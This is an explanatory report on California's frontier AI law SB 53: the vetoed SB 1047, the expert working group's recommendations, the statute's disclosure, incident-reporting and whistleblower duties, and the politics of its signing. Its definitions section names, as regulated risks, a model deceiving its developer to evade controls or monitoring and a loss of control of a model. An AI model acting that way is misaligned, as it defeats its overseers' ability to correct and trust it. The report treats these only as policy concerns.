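# California's SB 53 after the SB 1047 veto: transparency as the safety law that could pass

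## How did the veto of one safety bill lead to a call for transparency?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It mainly requires the developers of those models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, what they know about a model when they release it, and certain serious incidents. Its author, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed a month later. On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, argued for the kind of law that California then passed.

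### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sent to Newsom applied to "covered models", meaning AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

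SB 1047 dealt only with very large harms, which it called "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

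Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully and promptly (which the press called a "kill switch"), and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would describe the developer's tests for unreasonable risk, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether staff had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

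SB 1047's strongest provision would have barred developers from making a model available to anyone if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers also could not have used such a model in-house, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law.

From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted audit report too. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue over violations. The penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations up to 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

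### The fight over the bill

By then Wiener had already made concessions. In July 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sent a "Support If Amended" letter asking for a shift from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence. It wanted the state to hold companies liable when bad safety practices led to harm, rather than dictate those practices in advance. Wiener accepted part of this in mid-August. Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* reports that the amendments removed the bill's planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its tasks to an existing state agency. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* adds that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened.

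The final text of SB 1047 allowed large penalties for a violation that caused death, injury or damage, or posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It also allowed injunctions without requiring that anyone had already been harmed. The attorney general could plausibly have gone to court before a disaster, though not to collect the large penalties for a violation that endangered nobody.

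Even so, the concessions won Wiener only lukewarm support. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) credited the bill with "real incentives" for companies to think about foreseeable risks, but objected that the auditing rules and the agency's role still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred. ThePrint reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said the company was not certain. The rest of the industry mostly disliked the bill. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate instead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's technological lead, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto. Some members of Wiener's own party also opposed the bill, and the House Science Committee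 Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" after the August amendments.

AI safety and youth groups supported the bill, as did some people from inside the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill in June, and its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opened with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of risks up to human extinction. The Senate had by then passed an early version 32–1. The bill became milder over the summer but still gained opponents. The final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

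### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He accepted that the state might have to act without Congress, and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

The objection that mattered most for what came later was about size. Newsom wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. His claim about the technology held up rather well. Within four months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which showed how far the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen. The bill only partly addressed this problem. From 2027 a state agency would have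 revised the computing threshold every year, but the statute set the $100 million cost floor and adjusted it only for inflation, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the bill whatever computing threshold the agency chose.

The objection to the size threshold is much weaker as a reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to cover them as well, since leaving large models alone doesn't make small ones safer. But covering small models would have put new burdens on startups and researchers, which the bill's opponents didn't want. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the line at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it has the same gap. The most charitable reading is that he minded a size threshold less when it triggered disclosure than when it triggered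 audits and a ban on release. His veto message gives some support for this, because he raised the curtailing of innovation alongside the false sense of security. If so, he objected mainly to the severity of the duties and only secondarily to the size threshold.

He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, took critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards" to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was partly right, since a developer whose customers only drafted emails would still have needed a protocol and an auditor. Regulating the use makes sense for a tool that screens job applicants. It makes less sense for the harms SB 1047 was about, because the same model that drafts emails might also help someone make a weapon, and its developer cannot know in advance who will ask for that help.

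Last, Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology and were based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of where their capabilities were heading. The bill did provide for yearly updates to its computing thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. Newsom had a fair point about how little anyone knew, but he did not say what finding would have been enough and left that to the experts.

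### The working group

*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), published on the day of the veto, named three people to help the state develop "workable guardrails". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, and Jennifer Tour Chayes is the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024) scheduled a draft for early 2025, followed by public comment and a final report by the summer.

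The draft came out on 18 March 2025 and drew praise from a surprising range of people. CalMatters, a news site that covers state politics, quoted favorable reactions from Wiener, from a technology trade association and from supporters of the vetoed bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, said it "seems like progress to me" but wanted more specific proposals. The sharpest criticism came from Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group. Stein thought the draft mostly advised California to wait and see, which put at risk bills aimed at already well-documented harms.

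More than 60 submissions followed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in its final form on 17 June 2025. It "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", including SB 1047 and SB 53, although Stein had hoped for a list of legislative demands. But it expressed more concern than the draft. It added that evidence had grown since March that models could help novices towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of models. One example was a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The final report also added material on models used only inside the companies that build them, which a law about public releases would miss, and discussed whistleblower protection for people who are not employees.

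Another addition, on the relation between state and federal law, came as Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom presented the report as California's answer in the California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

### From old industries to "trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues begin with a dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. If lawmakers act on thin evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, it may arrive too late. Part of the answer is to consider evidence other than past harm, including modelling, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies. People can know what a nuclear weapon would do, for example, without watching one explode. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, but his own experts argued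 that a state may reasonably act before the data are in.

The other part is to pass laws that produce evidence, and to pass them early. The working group's example of waiting too long is the internet, whose designers built its basic protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, got out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became commercial it was too late to secure its foundations.

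The tobacco and energy cases are meant to show what happens when only the companies hold the evidence. By the 1950s independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The manufacturers' own research found the same, but in public they funded efforts to cast doubt on the link. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet, and weaker federal regulation preempted (overrode) stronger efforts by the states. The full record came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies more than $200 billion over 25 years. The oil industry acted similarly. A 1968 study for its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later modeled global warming with good accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

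Some of those who commented on the draft thought the comparison unfair, since AI companies publish safety frameworks and invite outside testers. The writers concede that they are not accusing anyone of the same motives. Another difference affects what the cases can prove. The tobacco and oil companies knew the answer and hid it, so disclosure would have helped a great deal, but AI developers often do not know what their models can do. Bommasani and colleagues write that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". Disclosure does not help much with what a company has never found out, so people outside the company also need to investigate.

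The report therefore describes its approach as "trust but verify", a phrase familiar from Cold War arms control. The state relies on developers' expertise and lets them design their own safety practices, but it also makes them publish what they do and ensures that outsiders can check it. The need for outside checks is easy to overlook because "transparency" has become the usual shorthand for the whole report. Yet the report states that transparency "is often insufficient and requires supplementary verification mechanisms". It also addresses the concern about "transparency washing", in which publishing documents becomes a substitute for changing anything.

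### What the experts recommended

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy called for developers to publish information about how they acquire training data, their safety practices, their security, their testing before release, and the effects of their models once in use. To show the gap in disclosure, it cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on what they make public. The average was 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for effects in use. The report favored disclosure to the public over reports to an agency, because journalists, academics and ordinary users are often the first to notice harm. It also expected the cost to be low, since companies already produce much of this material for themselves. However, the First Amendment restricts what a government can force anyone to say, and courts are more likely to uphold a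 disclosure rule when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A requirement to list the tests a company ran should therefore survive a challenge, but a requirement to give a frank opinion on how likely its model is to cause a disaster might not.

The working group's most concrete proposal for outside checks was a safe harbour, meaning legal protection, for independent researchers who test models for dangers. Many companies' terms of service let them ban or even sue these researchers, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for protection. The group called third-party assessment "essential" and argued that published, verified results would make companies compete on safety. But it proposed nothing as specific as SB 1047's yearly audit. Commenters had pointed out that the field was immature, with few agreed standards and poor access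 to the models. That is a fair reason to leave the details open, but it also made verification the easiest part of the package for a legislature to put off.

Some facts will come out only through whistleblowers. Most existing laws protect employees who report a breach of the law, but a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any law. The experts suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk more broadly, and left open whether to include contractors.

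They also proposed adverse event reporting, modeled on the systems that collect reports of aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Developers would have to report certain events, users could do so voluntarily, and the reports would go to agencies with the relevant expertise. The list of events should start narrow, so that agencies do not overlook important reports among trivial ones. Because a narrow list is likely to miss the unforeseen harms that the system is partly meant to catch, they recommend reviewing it often and giving agencies the power to extend it. They add that somebody has to read the reports, and that even mandatory systems suffer from underreporting.

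Finally, the experts partly agreed with Newsom about which developers a law should cover. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a poor guide to danger. It doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and better algorithms keep making any fixed threshold out of date. But developers can estimate compute before training starts, unlike test results or effects on the public. The experts therefore recommended that if lawmakers used compute at all, they use it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. They warned against generic measures of company size such as headcount, which could miss a small firm with a powerful model and catch a large one that was only experimenting with AI.

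The group's recommendations did not include a kill switch or a ban on dangerous releases, the toughest parts of SB 1047. Wiener had said in March that his office was considering which of the group's ideas to put into SB 53, but the bill still reflected few of them when the final report appeared. The version that the Senate had passed on 28 May was a whistleblower bill, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

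## What does SB 53 require, and what was cut from it?

Wiener took the outline of a much larger bill from the June report. Over the summer of 2025, the Legislature wrote many of the working group's disclosure proposals into SB 53, then removed the one provision that would have required companies to undergo an outside check. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The statute, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

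### A year under the law

Under SB 53, a company is a large frontier developer if it has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the company, and if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue unrelated to AI counts. The company need not have its headquarters in California. Wiener told legislators that doing business in the state is enough, according to a hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

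In January the company must have a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. Other subjects include the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), and the risk that a model gets around oversight while the company's staff are using it. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

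Suppose the company finishes a stronger model in March and lets its engineers use it for three months before release. SB 53 doesn't require a public report on the model until the company makes it available to outsiders other than testers. But the company must send Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the company tells Cal OES in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

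The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model in June. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It also summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card, which many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains all this. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety if published, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It must also publish a report for a substantially changed version of an old model, although it defines in its own framework what counts as substantial.

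A company that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to send Cal OES a short report. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Calling the police does not replace the report to Cal OES, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports. From 2027, it must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary that names no company.

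The company may not punish or silence certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company also has to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

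SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of SB 53 violations but not reports of dangers that break no law.

The attorney general can sue the company for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The company is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The statute does not specify whether a month of ignoring the framework would be one violation or thirty. SB 53 provides no other remedy for these violations, so the attorney general could not use it to stop a release.

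A startup with $50 million in revenue and an equally powerful model has far fewer obligations. Its transparency report needs to include only a website, a contact mechanism, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Wiener described this to the committee as "basic high level safety details", which overstates its safety content. The startup must also report critical safety incidents on the same deadlines, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. It doesn't need a framework, internal-use summaries or an anonymous channel. The clause on fines covers only large frontier developers, so a startup that hid an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53.

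### What counts as a critical safety incident

The statute lists four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

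A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

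The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

These definitions are narrow. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody has been hurt, the developer doesn't have to tell the state, even though the thieves could use the model for harm later. If a model escapes its developer's control and deletes another company's records, that doesn't count as the third kind of incident, because no person was injured. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a hacker used a model to shut down a power grid and directed it throughout, the attack would fall outside the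 definition, however much damage it caused.

SB 53's narrow list of reportable incidents follows the working group's advice, but the group also wanted agencies to be able to extend the list, and the law doesn't give Cal OES that power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

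### Companies write their own rules

SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A company could lawfully release a model that did badly on the company's own safety tests, as long as its framework allowed the release and it described the results honestly. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have left the attorney general and the courts to decide what was reasonable. SB 53 instead holds each company to what it has said. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, told it in July that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and "then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

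Suppose the imagined company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, but the company skips the test when a rival is about to launch. It has broken its framework and could be fined. If it then writes in its transparency report that the biologists did the test, it has also made a false statement and could be fined for that too. But if the framework had promised outside testing only "where appropriate", the attorney general would have a hard time proving a violation.

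So the law gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. But customers, journalists and rivals can read the framework, and a company that weakens a promise must publicly explain why, which creates some pressure to make and keep specific promises. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that without a legal requirement, competition could push companies to cut back the safety and disclosure programs they already had. This is probably the best argument for the design, because several companies had already published detailed frameworks, and SB 53 makes it illegal to quietly ignore them. It does much less to constrain companies that promised little.

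The rule on false statements could make companies less open about catastrophic risk. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language guide to the statute, worried that companies would avoid the subject altogether, because anything they said might later look misleading. Another replied that companies can't stay silent, because the law requires them to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. The first commenter pointed out that this doesn't help with interviews and blog posts, where executives have often been franker. The statute exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should reduce the problem, though cautious legal departments may still discourage executives from speaking.

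Enforcement also depends on someone discovering violations. The attorney general can read a company's framework and transparency report, but usually cannot see whether the company did what those documents describe. The July version of the bill addressed this problem.

### How the bill grew

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The April version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025), protected employees of AI developers who reported "critical risks" and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. It applied to developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. The committee received no timely opposition, and in May the Senate passed the bill 37–0.

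CalCompute stayed in every version. The final law requires a 14-member consortium to deliver a plan by 1 January 2027, but only if the Legislature provides the money.

On 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener amended the bill into a transparency measure. He announced the change the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The amended bill would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. It protected contractors as well as employees, but did not yet set the size of the fines.

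On 16 July Bauer-Kahan's committee, with Wiener's agreement, made the bill considerably tougher by adding independent audits. Its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025), compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. From 2030 an independent auditor would check every year whether each large developer had followed its protocol and send the attorney general a summary. The auditor would also have to identify any part of the protocol too unclear to check, which would have dealt directly with vague promises. The committee chose 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, and it thought creating demand for a useful new profession was a proper job for government.

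The committee also lowered the number of victims in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50, and added the 24-hour rule for emergencies. A developer would have to say whether it could shut its model down, though it would not need that ability. It would also have to report when a model first crossed one of the danger thresholds in its own protocol, which would have warned the state before anyone was hurt. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

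### What the September amendments removed

The bill changed again at the start of September. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. The table compares the amended bill with the July version and with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
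|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage test | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must say whether it has it | Not mentioned |
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
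| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Risk assessments of internal use | No separate report | Published | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | – | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |
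| Who can change the coverage test | State agency (computing threshold) | Attorney general | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

The loss of the audits matters most because nothing replaced them. A company's framework must still describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to hire any. Employees are therefore the most likely source of evidence that a company has broken its framework, but the amendments that removed the audits also protected fewer employees.

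In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that outside testers and auditors lost their protection along with other contractors. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, gave a reason in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information, and Gandhi thought that protecting too many people would make abuse more likely. That worry is reasonable when it concerns trade secrets leaking to the press, but it is a weaker reason to deny protection to a contractor who reports a danger confidentially to the attorney general.

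The signed law lowered the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for harmless violations. In the July version of the bill, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that had knowingly created a serious danger more than once. The maximum for an accidental and harmless violation, such as a late document, was $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days. The maximum for a deliberate but harmless violation, such as a lie that endangered nobody, was $100,000. The signed law has a single maximum of $1 million for all violations and no grace period. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company could face that fine for "a possible paperwork error", though a court would presumably fine a late document far less.

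The higher revenue threshold mostly helps mid-sized companies. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties under the July version of the bill, but has only the basic ones under the final law. A developer with $50 million would have had no duties under the July version, so the final law requires slightly more of it. The trade groups still objected to any test based on company size, and quoted the working group's warning against such tests.

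The amendments also narrowed the definitions. The July version had counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, along with a loss of control that damaged property. The amendments dropped the requirement to report models crossing danger thresholds. A catastrophe could no longer arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct", only from a single incident, so a fraud that took $2 billion from thousands of people in separate thefts might not qualify.

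Some changes added requirements. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, while the signed law adds that they must "comply with" it and lists failure to do so among the violations. The law also requires them to review the framework yearly.

Several accounts of SB 53 still include provisions from older drafts. Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) listed contractors among the protected workers after amendments had removed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written after the signing, also listed contractors, and it counted loss of control that causes major property damage as a reportable incident.

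Finally, the amendments preempt any local rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not impose the audits that the state had dropped. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day.

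## Why was this bill signed, and did safety advocates count it as progress?

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the working group's report had given California "a roadmap", that the bill balanced innovation with public safety, and that the country still had no national AI safety standards. The lack of national standards can't explain his change of mind, because there were none in 2024 either. The other two reasons explain more, but they leave out most of the politics.

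### Why Newsom signed

The report gave Newsom political cover. He had commissioned it, so rejecting a bill based on it would have been awkward. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) included a statement from the report's three leaders that the law "moves us towards" their principles. It is reasonable to infer that he would have vetoed the same bill without the report. Before the signing, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* said SB 53 was more likely to become law than its predecessor, partly because it relied on the report's recommendations. But the report could have given Newsom the same cover to sign a tougher bill, since it also called for outside verification. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that the report's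 recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that they barely discussed legal liability.

Wiener himself stressed the difference in liability between the two bills. On the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he called SB 1047 "a liability law" and added, "That didn't fly." The label is a little loose, since SB 1047 would also have banned some releases outright. While SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of the audits among changes made "to address opposition concerns". These documents show that legislators cut the bill to make it more acceptable, but not that Newsom would have vetoed it with the audits left in. His signing message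 mentions neither audits nor liability.

Newsom's administration helped shape the final text, as Encode had told legislators. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, confirmed this to the San Francisco Public Press and said that technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics had also taken part. Wiener later thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". The changes the governor's office asked for are unknown. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had made particular edits. Still, the administration's involvement is probably the best single explanation for the signature, because a governor whose staff have helped negotiate a bill has little reason to veto it. Five days before signing, Newsom said that a bill on his desk, which he didn't name, struck "the right balance" and that "We worked with industry,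 but we didn't submit to industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025).

The companies' influence on the signing is harder to assess. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments, and preferred its disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Support from a company the law would regulate probably made it harder for opponents to call the law unworkable. But there is no direct evidence that the endorsement swayed Newsom, and Anthropic's lukewarm support for SB 1047 in 2024 had not prevented its veto.

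Meta softened its tone after Newsom had already signed SB 53, when a spokesperson called the law "a positive step" in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In August, Meta had launched a political fundraising group to oppose AI regulation in the state. That same month, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed up to the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It got a small part of what it asked for, since SB 53 lets Cal OES accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. After the signing, OpenAI praised the law's "critical path toward harmonization" with the federal government.

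The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have kept any such bill from taking effect. The US Senate rejected it 99–1 that summer, and Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, took the vote as a sign that states should act. It is less clear whether the attempt also gave Newsom a motive to sign. In his message he wrote of "pressing the federal government to act on national standards", and by then Senator Ted Cruz had revived the moratorium proposal. A law in force would give California something to defend or bargain with, but Newsom did not give that as a reason.

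Public opinion doesn't explain much either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite polls that, according to Wiener, had shown close to 80% support for it. Transformer noted that Newsom might run for president in 2028 and could gain from standing up to large technology companies, but it also quoted Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, who said "He needs money from the tech industry." A mild law would serve both purposes, so this motive is plausible, but nobody has documented it.

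### Who still objected

Two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), urged Newsom to veto the bill (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). CCIA had also written to legislators with the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. They also warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal the risk summaries sent to Cal OES. The law tells the agency to restrict access to the summaries, but the worry is fair, since a collection of companies' assessments of their most dangerous models would be an attractive target.

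Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz granted that SB 53 had "thoughtful provisions" for startups but objected that it regulated how companies develop the technology, which could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. That objection seems inconsistent with the statute, which sets no technical standard and requires little of small companies. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the worry "overblown" in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025). Woodside said that training a model large enough to fall under the law costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a tiny startup could not afford.

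McCune's other complaint, that 50 states might pass 50 different laws, was stronger. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, gave the example of a Michigan bill with no computing threshold. The bill would cover any company that had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, so a developer could be exempt from SB 53's duties but subject to Michigan's.

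### How safety advocates judged it

The sponsors valued the bill mainly because it would hold companies to their promises. Encode AI (2025) said in July that it would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Such commitments had proved hard to enforce, and the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter mentioned that dozens of British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its commitments. Many companies, though not Meta, had also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a safety framework but lets them keep the full version private. For most of the companies it covers, SB 53 therefore added a requirement to publish the framework and a state official who could sue over a broken promise.

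Woodside also adopted the working group's argument that a law can produce the evidence for later rules, and called SB 53's requirements "evidence-generating policy". The third sponsor was Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group. Its *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) called the bill a "breakthrough" but focused mostly on CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster.

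In July, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work led to modern AI, described SB 53 as a step towards dealing with severe risks. The bill at that point still counted any theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident. After the final version passed, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, urged Newsom to sign it and said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

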